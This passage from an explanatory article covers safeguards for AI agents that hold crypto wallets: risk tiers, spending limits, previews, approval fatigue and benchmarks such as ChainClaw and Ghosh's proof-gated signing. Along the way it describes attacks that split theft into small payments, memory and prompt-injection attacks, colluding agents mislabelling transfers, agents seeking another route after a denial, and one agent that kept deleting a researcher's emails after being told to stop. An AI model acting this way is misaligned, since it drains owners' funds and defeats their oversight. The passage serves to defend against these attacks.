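| Transfer ownership of the vault | $2,000 today | 1 | $2,000 or more | 4 | The new owner controls the vault and whatever it receives later |

The $1,000 swap gets a lower tier than a $5 payment to a stranger because the wallet gets at least $990 worth of ether in return. If the agent sets the minimum return to zero, the whole $1,000 is at risk and the swap moves up to tier 3. The same applies if the exchange is unfamiliar, because a fake exchange can ignore the minimum.

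The exchange also needs an allowance of 1,000 USDC to collect the payment. If the agent approves the allowance and swaps in one batch, the swap uses it up and no allowance remains at step 4. If the agent signs the approval separately, the approval exposes $1,000 by itself and belongs in tier 3. Ghosh's guard also checks the allowances that remain after a batch, so it doesn't count an approval that the swap uses up completely.

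The extra tier for a new address is harder to defend, because a new address makes a mistake more likely but not more severe. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats severity and likelihood separately. It first scores how bad an action would be, from 0 to 1, by multiplying a fixed base score for the tool by a factor for the size of the action. It then multiplies the result by the estimated chance that the action is wrong.

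For example, transfers might have a base score of 0.5, multiplied by 0.01 for a $5 transfer and by 2 for a $5,000 transfer, giving scores of 0.005 and 1. If each transfer had a 20% chance of being wrong, the expected harm would be 0.001 for the smaller transfer and 0.2 for the larger. The call_contract tool has no typical effect, so its base score would have to depend on the decoded function.

Keeping severity and likelihood separate is cleaner, but it requires a reliable estimate of the chance of a mistake. Raising the tier by a fixed amount for new recipients is cruder but much easier to check. It also protects against an attacker who first gets the agent to make a tiny payment, so that the address looks familiar when a larger request arrives. This protection works only if the owner decides which payees are known. If the software added every address it had paid, the tiny payment would be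 enough to make the attacker's address known.

Defining the tiers as percentages of a wallet can understate the severity of payments from larger wallets. The upper limit of tier 1 is 0.2% of this wallet. In a $10 million wallet, the same percentage would put a $20,000 payment in the same tier as the purchase of a cup of coffee. Fixed dollar limits avoid this problem, but someone has to choose them.

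### Approvals that outlast the decision

Revoking an approval protects only the tokens that the spender hasn't taken yet. An approval that is easy to undo at first can therefore lead to a permanent loss later, without another signature from the owner.

The amount at risk can also change after a user signs an approval. According to CoinMarketCap's *Phishing Attack Victim Loses $908K After 15-Month Dormant Scam*, a user signed a malicious approval in April 2024, then deposited $762,397 and $146,154 into the wallet in July 2025. The attacker took both deposits, a total of $908,551 in USDC, 458 days after the approval.

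A tier based on the wallet's balance in April 2024 would have been a poor predictor of this loss. If the wallet was nearly empty then, the call would have looked almost harmless. The table therefore puts unlimited approvals in tier 4 whatever the balance.

The software should also keep a list of outstanding approvals and rate them again when the balance changes. A wallet can't refuse an incoming token transfer, but it can warn the owner before a planned deposit. If an unfamiliar spender has an unlimited allowance, the owner can revoke the allowance first or send the money to another wallet.

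### Votes and new contracts

Some calls have no obvious dollar value. For example, many blockchain projects let token holders vote on proposals, and an agent may vote on its owner's behalf. The vote doesn't move money, grant an allowance or change an owner, so Step 4 would find nothing, and carelessly written software would put the call in tier 1.

Suppose the proposal would pay $2 million from a project's funds to a single address. If the wallet has 0.01% of the votes, its vote will almost certainly not change the result. If it has the deciding votes, a mistake could cost other people $2 million without directly costing the wallet's owner anything. Simulating only the vote won't show the payment, but a simulator that lets the user alter the copied state can run the proposal as if it had passed. The software can then list the proposal's effects and consider them together with the wallet's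 share of the votes.

Deploying a contract has a similar problem. The deployment costs only the network fee, and the harm depends on what people do with the contract later. A bug could trap their deposits, or the contract could be a pyramid scheme like those Marino and Juels describe. The software might put a deployment in tier 2 if the code matches a reviewed template that includes a pause function, and in tier 4 otherwise.

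Mohammadi suggests recording several kinds of harm separately when a single number doesn't fit, such as money, lost data, lost service and legal trouble. This at least keeps the other harms visible when a call loses no money. But the experiments measured harm only in money, and someone would still have to decide how much legal trouble belongs in each tier. For votes and deployments, a short list of fixed rules is probably more useful than an invented dollar figure.

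### Small calls that add up

If each call is rated on its own, an attacker can exploit this by keeping every call small. Ghosh tested such an attack, in which an agent made 20 to 30 swaps through a dishonest exchange. Each swap lost about 1.8% of its value, which could pass for an ordinary trading cost. Without a guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800 per series of swaps.

In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker moved $1.5 million past a limit of $50,000 per purchase by splitting it into smaller transfers. When the system kept a running total of the exposure, only $459,000 got through, however finely the attacker split the money.

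The same thing can happen without an attacker. Mohammadi gave 50 agents a joint risk limit of $250,000 and had them all react to the same price jump. Each purchase was within the individual limit, but together the agents exceeded the joint limit by an average factor of 2.4. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. An owner who lets several agents use one wallet should count their calls together.

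The software can account for earlier calls by rating the running total instead of the latest amount. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a similar method, in which earlier risky steps reduce the risk allowed for later steps in the same task. Suppose an agent using the example wallet keeps paying $5 to the same payee, and the software ignores possible refunds. The fifth payment brings the total to $25 and moves into tier 2, and the 101st brings it to $505 and moves into tier 3.

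If an agent approves the same spender for $100 twice, the allowance is still $100, because the second approval replaces the first. Approving ten different spenders for $100 each exposes $1,000, or the wallet's whole balance if it holds less. The software therefore has to add up the current allowances across spenders rather than every approval the agent has signed.

Some combinations are dangerous for reasons other than the total amount. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) uses the term "session-level action risks" for actions that seem reasonable alone but not given the actions before them. For example, one agent might read private data and another might later send it to an outsider. The fake giveaway described earlier also works this way, with an approval followed by a claim.

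Running totals can also increase harm. When Zhang and colleagues added one to their system in a simulation of 20-action tasks, the share of tasks with a seriously harmful error rose from 7.02% to 11.82%, though the system spent the same amount of computing on checks. Once the total reached its limit, the system gave extra scrutiny to minor actions late in the task, using computing that would have prevented more harm elsewhere.

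This result conflicts with Mohammadi's less than it first appears to, because the errors in Zhang and colleagues' simulation were random and nobody was splitting a large theft into small pieces. The simulation also assumed how well each check works, for example that human approval removes 96% of errors. Still, the result suggests that a running total shouldn't make every later call suspicious. The software could instead keep a separate total for each recipient and spender, with a looser limit on the total for the whole wallet to catch an attacker who uses many addresses.

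### ChainClaw

ChainClaw, published in August 2026, implements several of these steps. It extends OpenClaw, the framework that Lobstar Wilde ran on, with checks for blockchain transactions.

ChainClaw labels each action the agent proposes as passive (only observing the chain) or state-changing. It then calculates a risk score from warning signs such as unusual transaction patterns, activity across several chains and abnormally frequent transactions. Further signs can raise the score but never lower it, so an attacker can't cancel out a warning by adding reassuring details. ChainClaw also flags any missing chain data.

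Next, hard rules block any malicious or forbidden action. A language model then reassesses the remaining cases using the address's history, market conditions and whether the intended action fits the state of the chain. Wei and colleagues don't specify whether the model can lower a risk label as well as raise it. If it can, it could undo some of the protection of the one-way score.

Finally, the user sees either an explanation of why ChainClaw blocked the action or a plain-language preview with the estimated fee. The part of the system that plans actions never has access to the private key.

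Wei and colleagues tested ChainClaw on seven tasks against OpenClaw, LangChain (a toolkit for building applications with language models) and ReAct (a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools). All four used the same model, moonshot-v1-8k. Each cell of the table shows the correctness score followed by the safety score, which is the share of illegal operations the system blocked. The safety score doesn't apply to the two reading tasks.

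| Task | ReAct | LangChain | OpenClaw | ChainClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ether balance | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Read a token allowance | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Send 10 USDC | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Approve 100 USDC | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Approve, then swap | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
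| Refuse to drain the wallet | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| React to an event on the chain | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Most importantly, ChainClaw blocked every attempt to drain the wallet, while OpenClaw blocked none. But the other three systems are general-purpose tools without ChainClaw's transaction checks, so the comparison suggests that some checking is better than none but can't show whether ChainClaw is better than another guard, such as Ghosh's.

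ChainClaw's perfect score on every measure is also a reason for caution. Wei and colleagues designed the benchmark around the problems that ChainClaw addresses, and they don't report how many test cases each task had. The efficiency scores are especially odd because each is 1 minus the share of the allowed time or resources used. A perfect score would mean that ChainClaw used none.

When Wei and colleagues removed the guard, ChainClaw's safety score for sending 10 USDC fell to 0.40. It is also hard to explain why this is lower than the 0.75 that OpenClaw, which never had that guard, scored on the same task.

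The tests used one older model, and the systems never broadcast a state-changing transaction, so state drift couldn't affect the results. In a separate study, 12 people compared ChainClaw with an OpenClaw-style system in three scenarios. They preferred ChainClaw 72% of the time and rated its safety 6.31 out of 7, compared with 4.18 for the other system. These ratings measure how safe each system felt to participants, and an explanation before each signature would probably improve them even if the checks were mediocre.

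### Who should set the tier

The agent that proposes a call shouldn't rate it, because instructions that corrupt the call can also corrupt the rating. In Mohammadi's design, a trusted registry assigns each call's effect type without input from the agent. When the simulation let colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable, the system exceeded its risk limit in 77% of runs.

The developer of a tool or contract knows what the code is supposed to do, but not how much money is in a given wallet. Developers also often label their tools badly, as the surveys of MCP servers found, and scammers will label theirs dishonestly. The wallet's software has the balances, existing allowances and list of known payees, so it can calculate the call's severity. The owner should set the dollar limits, because the owner bears the loss.

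It is less clear how much a language model should contribute. ChainClaw's results favour including one. On the wallet-draining task, the safety score was zero without the guard, 0.60 with hard rules alone and 1.00 with hard rules plus a second check by the model. These numbers have the same weaknesses as the rest of the benchmark.

Ghosh's experiments provide better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the transactions in 120 scenarios, half of them attacks, and decided whether to allow each one. The table compares the model with fixed rules. Some of the totals are sums of Ghosh's results for each type of scenario. The fourth row is inferred from those results because Ghosh didn't test that combination.

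| Check before signing | Attacks stopped, out of 60 | Harmless scenarios refused, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 35 | 9 |
| Model that also sees a simulation | 35 | 1 |
| Fixed rules applied to a simulation | 41 | 2 |
| Fixed rules applied to a simulation, plus the model without it | 49 | 9 or 10 |
| Fixed list of allowed contracts, functions and recipients | 50 | 10 |

The model and the rules each caught cases that the other missed. The model flagged all five large swaps with a minimum output of zero, although nothing had gone wrong yet. The rules allowed these swaps because the simulated price was fair. The model approved all five deposits to a fake bridge, which looked just like deposits to a real one. The rules refused them because money left the wallet and nothing came back. They would refuse deposits to a genuine bridge for the same reason, unless the owner had listed it.

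Giving the model the simulation result had mixed effects. It caught all five fake exchanges, compared with one without the simulation, and refused fewer harmless swaps. But it also approved all five attacks in which someone replaced a contract's code after the check, compared with two without the simulation. The clean result seems to have made the model more confident about a contract that was about to change.

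The plain list did as well as the combination of rules and model. The test probably favored the list, since most of the attacks used contracts that weren't on it. A list would be much less convenient for an agent that often needs new contracts. Ghosh's full system, which also checks the outcome on the chain, stopped 56 of the 60 attacks.

It is probably best to have fixed rules calculate a minimum tier that the model can raise but never lower. An attacker who fooled the model then couldn't get a call rated below that minimum. Fixed rules also give the same result every time, so the owner can check in advance how they treat an unlimited approval. The drawback is that a model that overestimates severity could push many ordinary calls into higher tiers. An attacker might cause this on purpose by planting alarming text that makes the model flag everything until the owner stops reading the warnings.

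## Limits and approvals attached to each tier

Tiers protect a wallet only if the software handles each tier's calls differently. This table continues the example of the $10,000 wallet, and both the tiers and the responses are invented.

| Tier | Permanent loss if the call is a mistake | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Log the call and run it |
| 1 | Up to $20 | Run it if the contract and function are on the owner's list and the budget has room |
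| 2 | Up to $500 | Notify the owner, wait an hour, then run it unless the owner objects |
| 3 | Up to $2,500 | Run it only after the owner has approved a preview |
| 4 | More, or no known maximum | Refuse it |

The log covers every tier, and everything above tier 0 counts towards the budget.

### From a log entry to a refusal

Logging lets the owner work out later what went wrong, but it doesn't stop any action. Yin also logs every refusal with the name of the check that caused it, because a check that refuses silently looks the same as one that never ran. Someone who takes over the agent may try to edit the log. The proposed Ethereum standard *ERC-8196* links each entry to the one before it with a hash, so a later edit breaks the chain.

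An allowlist specifies the contracts, functions or recipients that an agent may use. It works well against unlisted contracts and recipients, but less well against misuse of listed ones. In Circle's *Custom policies*, for example, the contract allowlist checks which contract the agent calls but not which spender it approves. If the owner lists the USDC contract, the agent can approve any spender unless the owner adds a separate rule about recipients. If the owner leaves the USDC contract off, swaps and bridges that need a new approval stop working. Neither choice affects older allowances, which a spender can use without going through Circle.

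A per-transaction limit prevents a single large loss, and a session budget caps what an agent can lose or spend across a series of transactions. Each call must satisfy both. In an example from Cobo's *Spend limits*, a $400 transfer is within the per-transaction limit but fails because the 24-hour limit is nearly used up.

Spending limits differ in what they count. Under MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, an agent that swaps 10 USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for DAI has used $20 of its limit, although the wallet still holds about $10. Circle counts the full amount of a token approval when the agent submits it, so a swap counts once, at that step. Ghosh counts only losses, meaning value that leaves the wallet without going to a listed payee or being exchanged for something of equivalent value. That suits a trading agent, which might trade its whole balance several times a day, but the software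 needs a reliable price for everything the wallet receives.

A delay before signing gives the owner time to object, since the few seconds after broadcast are too short for that. Because the transaction goes ahead if the owner doesn't respond, a delay makes sense only for losses the owner could bear. The simulation also becomes outdated during the wait, so the software has to rerun it and rate the call again before signing.

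Refusal suits calls that the owner never wants the agent to make, such as handing over a vault, but it may not stop the agent from trying other ways. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route after a person denies a request. An agent that can't get an unlimited approval might ask for a signed permit with the same effect, or split a payment into smaller ones. Cobo's refusal messages include the limit, the current total and the time when more room will open up. These details help an honest agent plan, but a misled one can use them to work out how large its next payment can be.

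### Where to enforce a rule

The same $500 limit can sit in four places, with quite different results.

| Place | What the rule covers | How an attacker could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | What the model tries to do | Mislead the model |
| The tool server | Calls to that server's tools | Reach the wallet through another tool |
| The signing service | Every signature made with its key | Break into the service, or get hold of the owner's approval codes |
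| The smart-contract wallet | Every transaction the wallet makes | Find a flaw in its code, or steal a key with wider permissions |

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and continued when told to stop. Instructions do help somewhat. In the CrAIBench trading tasks, a confirmation rule in the prompt roughly halved the success rate of memory attacks against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the attacks that still succeed can take as much money as before.

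*Agent Contracts* (2026) calls a limit in the prompt soft enforcement, because it works only if the model follows it. With hard enforcement, an outside monitor counts what the agent has used and halts the agent at the limit. An attacker who controls the model can take all $10,000 if the $500 limit is only in the prompt, but no more than $500 if the limit is in the wallet's code. With the limit in code, the owner can work out the worst case without knowing anything about the model.

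Rules on the blockchain are the hardest to evade, but *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) warns that they can be rigid, expensive and too public for some institutions. It recommends keeping simple limits close to the wallet, such as spending caps, time windows and approved counterparties. It would leave questions that need judgement, such as whether a permitted counterparty is suitable, to software off the chain.

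The procedure for changing a rule matters as much as the rule. According to MetaMask's *Trading modes*, an owner has to approve a switch to the wallet's looser mode through a second channel, while a switch back to the stricter mode takes effect at once. Circle emails a one-time code before it changes a policy. Many people give their agents access to their email, and an agent that can open that inbox could confirm its own request, so the codes should go to an account the agent can't read.

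### Delegations and session keys

A delegation gives an agent part of an account's authority, often through a session key. MegaETH's *AI agent guide* shows how to derive a delegation from a request to rebalance a vault every six hours, using at most 0.2 ETH a day. The resulting permission covers one function, `rebalance()`, on one contract, has a daily limit of 0.2 ETH, and expires after an hour.

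The permission in that example would expire five hours before the second rebalancing, so it doesn't fit the request. A short expiry limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, but the owner has to keep renewing the permission. The owner can instead grant a longer permission and revoke it if there is a problem, but this helps only if someone notices the problem in time. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* notes that revoking a session key doesn't require moving the funds, and that a wallet can also limit how often the agent acts, for example to once in 24 hours.

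A permission can also be broader than it looks. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who lets an agent pay a coffee merchant up to 25 USDC by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit that names the merchant, 25 USDC and Friday, so every field on the screen matches the buyer's instructions. But Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit. The allowance it creates has no end date, so anyone who steals the merchant's key next month can send 25 of the buyer's USDC to any address. A simulation of the permit shows no change in the buyer's balance.

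You et al. therefore propose a stricter test, in which every series of transfers that a signature makes possible must meet the owner's conditions. To pass, the signed object must fix who gets paid, cap the total and limit when the transfer itself can happen. Ordinary approvals and permits to a merchant can't pass, whatever values their fields contain, because the spender chooses the recipient.

A small omission can make an otherwise safe delegation unsafe. Suppose a delegation requires the first argument of every call to be the merchant's address, and allows both `transfer` and `approve`. A call to `approve` gives the merchant an allowance, which the merchant can use to send the tokens anywhere. The delegation is safe only if `transfer` is the only function it permits.

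The researchers built a checker called Closure and tested it on 2,130 signed objects, 1,680 of which allowed at least one forbidden transfer. Closure rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. Simulating the intended payment missed 840 of the bad objects, and checking the displayed fields together with an address allowlist missed 265. Because the researchers created both the checker and the test objects, the perfect score mainly shows that Closure's rules match the contracts they studied. Closure also needs correct lists of payees' addresses and of contracts with trusted code.

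Yin's delegations have a different weakness, because they list permitted tools but not amounts. An agent permitted only to transfer can't swap, even after a prompt injection, but it can send ten units when its owner asks it to send one. Yin thinks the most valuable single extension of the system would be to add caps and recipient lists to these permissions.

### What agent wallets enforce by default

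MetaMask's agent wallet defaults to Guard Mode, the stricter of its two modes, and the looser one is called Beast Mode, according to Blockhead's *MetaMask launches agentic wallet* (2026). Coinbase has one wallet service in which an agent can only pay for x402 services, and another, the Agentic Wallet CLI, in which it can also send and trade. AWS's *SessionLimits* requires developers who set session limits to specify a maximum spend.

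| Wallet | Limits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMask, Guard Mode | Allowlists of networks, addresses and token recipients, plus a 24-hour outflow limit chosen by the owner | Signed messages such as Permit2 authorisations don't count towards the outflow limit |
| MetaMask, Beast Mode | Threat scanning, with approval for malicious or risky transactions | No allowlists and no outflow limit |
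| Circle | 100 USDC a month unless the owner sets another limit | The limit covers only USDC and EURC, and contract allowlists are optional |
| Coinbase, x402 payments only | Caps per call and per session, which the agent can't change | The agent can still pay a dishonest seller, up to the cap |
| Coinbase, Agentic Wallet CLI | Configurable caps per transaction and per session, plus screening for sanctions and high-risk addresses | The agent can send to an address that passes the screening |
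| AWS | A maximum spend per session | The developer may set it too high |

Circle's default is the most protective for an owner who configures nothing, at least if the wallet holds mainly USDC. The others depend more on the limit that the owner or developer picks. For example, a $10,000 daily limit would still let an agent empty a $10,000 wallet in one day.

Sources disagree on how MetaMask handles transactions that its scanner flags as malicious. Blockhead reports that MetaMask rejects them automatically, while MetaMask itself says they wait for the owner to approve or reject them. The difference matters because an owner in a hurry might approve a flagged transaction, which automatic rejection would prevent.

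### What a preview has to show

Before approving a transaction, a person needs to see its effect in terms they can compare with what they asked for. Yin describes every holding by four coordinates: wallet, chain, address and protocol (the token or service that holds the value). A preview shows the coordinates before and after the transaction, with the amount. The preview for the deposit of 54.33 USDC with Hyperliquid discussed earlier would look like this.

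| | Wallet | Chain | Address | Protocol | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Owner's | Arbitrum | Owner's Arbitrum address | USDC | 54.33 |
| After | Owner's | Hyperliquid | Owner's Hyperliquid address | USDC in a trading account | 54.33 |

The raw call looked like a payment of the whole balance to a stranger, but the preview shows that the money should still belong to the owner afterwards. The preview also exposes requests too vague to carry out. If a user asks an agent to move their stablecoins "somewhere safer", the agent can't fill in the second row, so it has to ask what the user means before it can get a signature.

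The four coordinates describe balances, but an approval or a change of ownership doesn't change any balance. For those calls, the preview also needs to show the spender or new owner, the most they could take, and when the permission ends. In the coffee example, a line reading "no end date" would have revealed the problem.

Many approval prompts today are much less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. The prompts showed a command, such as one that runs a script, but not what the script would do to the files. Similarly, a wallet that asks its owner to approve a string of calldata doesn't show what the transaction will do.

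*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. In the fake giveaway described earlier, the call to `claim` seems harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the preceding approval, so the preview should show the two together. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also state whether the user could recover from the action. For a token approval, an honest prompt would state that the owner can revoke it, but only until the spender takes the money.

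A reviewer may also want to change an action instead of only approving or rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change an action's parameters before it runs. A wallet owner could use something similar to reduce an unlimited spending approval to $100.

### Habitual consent

People who see many prompts stop reading them. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they have used it 750 times, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. The Singapore Consensus notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have probably moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works for code because they can usually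 restore it, but a blockchain payment may already be final when they interrupt.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

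Anthropic sells the automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an owner with $10,000 at stake. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time, one relied on an automated reviewer, and one wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

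The people who wrote rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the group that approved actions one at a time, and 14.5 points fewer than the automated reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly put off the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

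In Yan's study, having people approve each action did slightly better than automated review, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The gap of about six points may be due to chance. The two studies also used very different tasks, and 18 prompts are too few to tire most people. Together the studies suggest that people can review a handful of requests reasonably well but do rather badly with fifty.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument about guards in general. A guard that sends its reviewer 500 requests a day may be less safe than one that sends five, because the routine requests use up the attention that the dangerous one needs. The boundary of tier 3 in the example wallet should therefore depend partly on how many requests a day fall above it. A boundary that produces 40 is probably too low, even if each one looks worth checking. Guards can easily send too many requests. The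 one in the replay study discussed earlier would have paused most successful harmless runs.

Asking owners to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe ones, because some of those rejections must be about quality. An owner could approve "swap 200 USDC for ether, then pay Alice 100 USDC" once, and the wallet could block any transaction that isn't part of that plan.

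### The previewed transaction, once or not at all

Approval is worth little if the wallet then does something else. Yin proves a guarantee about this, called execution fidelity:

real(σ) ∈ {∅, {τ}}

Here σ is a session, meaning one request and everything that follows from it, and τ is the previewed transaction. The set real(σ) contains what actually happened on the blockchain, counting repeats. The formula means that either nothing happened (∅) or the previewed transaction happened exactly once.

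The proof covers the three ways this could fail. To prevent an unapproved transaction, the software derives the signing key only after someone has confirmed the preview or, if the owner is away, after it has checked the agent's delegation. To prevent an altered transaction, it reads the balance from the chain just before signing and, if there isn't enough money, refuses the transaction rather than reducing the amount. To prevent a duplicate, it reports an unclear result as unclear, makes the agent check the chain before any retry, and discards copies of an outside request that arrive within 30 seconds.

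Yin acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't ensure the preview matches what the user meant. It is weaker when the owner is away, since nobody compares the preview with the request. A duplicate request that arrives after 30 seconds counts as a new session, so the agent could pay again. A plan with several steps can also stop partway, for example after the swap but before the transfer to another chain.

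The proof also assumes that the code is correct, but in Yin's system, as described earlier, a mishandled "false" once broke the confirmation rule. The rules also don't stop other traders from moving the price before a swap executes. The wallet would still carry out the approved swap once, but the owner would get less for the money.

To test the system, Yin wrote 60 requests designed to provoke its known types of failure. Each model attempted them with the full set of checks, and again as a bare agent with the same tools but no preview, balance check or verification afterwards. The table shows how often the outcome was correct.

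| Model | With the checks | Bare agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7% | 10.2% | 71.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 86.7% | 10.0% | 76.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 60.0% | 56.7% | 3.3 |
| gpt-5-nano | 36.8% | 31.7% | 5.1 |

The checks added about 74 points on average for Claude and MiniMax but only about three for Gemini. Gemini was already cautious without the checks, declining to use a tool that could change anything in 46 of 60 runs, and a refusal counts as correct whenever the request shouldn't go through. The gpt-5-nano result with the checks comes from only 19 cases because many of its sessions ran out of time.

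A company could therefore make the same safety system look essential or nearly useless by choosing which model to test it with. Anyone comparing two wallets needs to know which model each company used, and preferably to see results for several. The small gain for Gemini also doesn't mean its users can do without the checks, because a reluctant model can't detect whether a payment that seemed to fail actually went through.

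The 74-point improvement may overstate the benefit in a real wallet. Yin gave the bare agent a single turn and recorded whether it tried to use a write tool, so the agent could not see a result and reconsider. The 60 requests are also weak evidence about which checks matter. Claude scored slightly higher with the balance check off (83.3%) than with it on, perhaps because the model looked up balances itself. Yin tested five of the other checks separately. Switching one off cut the score from 20 out of 20 to between 0 and 8, but the same person wrote the tests and the checks.

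### Bounds checked inside the transaction

Yin's software last checks whether a transaction can go ahead just before the wallet signs it, but the chain can still change before a block includes the transaction. Ghosh's *Proof-Gated Signing* extends the protection to the moment the transaction executes. Its guard simulates the call and turns the simulated result, less a small tolerance, into a set of conditions. If the guard can prove that any result meeting these conditions satisfies the owner's policy, it attaches them to the transaction. The smart-contract wallet then runs the call and tests the conditions within the same transaction, and the whole transaction reverts if any condition fails.

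Take the swap from the discussion of state drift, in which an agent pays 10,000 USDC into an exchange contract and expects 3.96 WETH at a market price of $2,500. Ghosh's settings let the wallet receive up to 1% less than the simulation predicted, so the minimum is

3.96 × 0.99 = 3.92 WETH.

The guard then checks that even this result would satisfy the owner's policy, which allows a loss of 3% of the value sent plus $25. Since its prices may be slightly wrong, it assumes that each could be off by 0.5% in either direction. The worst case is USDC at $1.005 and WETH at $2,487.50:

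possible loss = 10,000 × 1.005 − 3.92 × 2,487.50 = $299

permitted loss = 0.03 × 10,050 + 25 = $326.50

The loss is within the policy, and within the $5,000 session budget if the agent hasn't used most of it, so the guard signs. If another trader then buys WETH just before the agent's swap, reducing its return to 3.28 WETH, the transaction reverts because that is below the 3.92 WETH minimum. The wallet keeps its 10,000 USDC but loses the network fee. A trader who read the minimum in the pending transaction could still push the return down to 3.92 WETH and cost the owner about $100, so the 1% tolerance affects security as well as convenience.

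The conditions can also cover allowances, contract ownership and what a payee receives. Checking what the payee receives catches the token fee increase described earlier, which doesn't show up in the wallet's own balance.

Ghosh tested the system on 260 scripted scenarios, of which 140 were harmful and 120 were benign.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Benign scenarios passed | Total gained by attackers |
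|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, without conditions on the chain | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full system without the check on payees | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full system | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The on-chain conditions account for most of the improvement over simulation. In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the chain's state changed after the check, and simulation alone missed all 50. The allowlist missed 40 because the contracts involved were on the list. With the full system, 40 of the 50 transactions reverted. The other ten went through, but the attacker couldn't find a profitable move within the bounds.

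All nine failures of the full system came from the series of small losing swaps described earlier, which no check on a single transaction could have caught. The $5,000 budget limited the damage, and no attacker gained more than $4,760 in a session. But an attacker who can start a new session gets a new budget, so an owner should also cap the total over a day or a week.

The conditions add a median of about 41,000 units of gas to a transaction, a 46% increase for the small batches in the test. With ether at $2,500, that costs about $0.10 when gas is 1 gwei per unit and about $3 when it is 30 gwei. Either amount is trivial for a $10,000 swap, but $3 is far too much to add to a $5 payment. The owner of the example wallet might therefore use the conditions for tier 2 and above and rely on the budget for lower tiers.

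The guard also blocks some legitimate transactions. The three benign scenarios it refused were all swaps of more than $100,000. In a separate test, Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 ordinary transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. Of the 17 that did not, four would have failed anyway, four were large swaps, and nine would have exceeded the session budget, which counts normal trading costs as losses. When exchange prices drifted away from the guard's own price source, only 155 passed. A busy agent would need a larger budget, which would put more of its owner's money at risk.

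Ghosh designed both the system and the scenarios, so the 93.6% applies only to these attacks. The guarantee also depends on what the owner supplies. If the policy is too loose or the price source is wrong, the wallet will enforce the wrong bounds. If the agent has a key that can call the wallet's unguarded functions, it can skip the checks.

The guarantee doesn't cover NFTs or other assets without a tracked price, and the guard blocks transactions that move tokens it can't price. The system also doesn't cover signed messages such as permits, which would need a separate check, perhaps one like Closure. An attacker can change the chain's state to make an agent's transactions revert, which wastes fees and interrupts the agent's work even though the assets don't move.

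Ghosh did not measure how often real transactions execute differently from their simulations, and considers that measurement the most useful next step. Until someone makes it, an owner can't tell how often the extra gas would prevent a loss.
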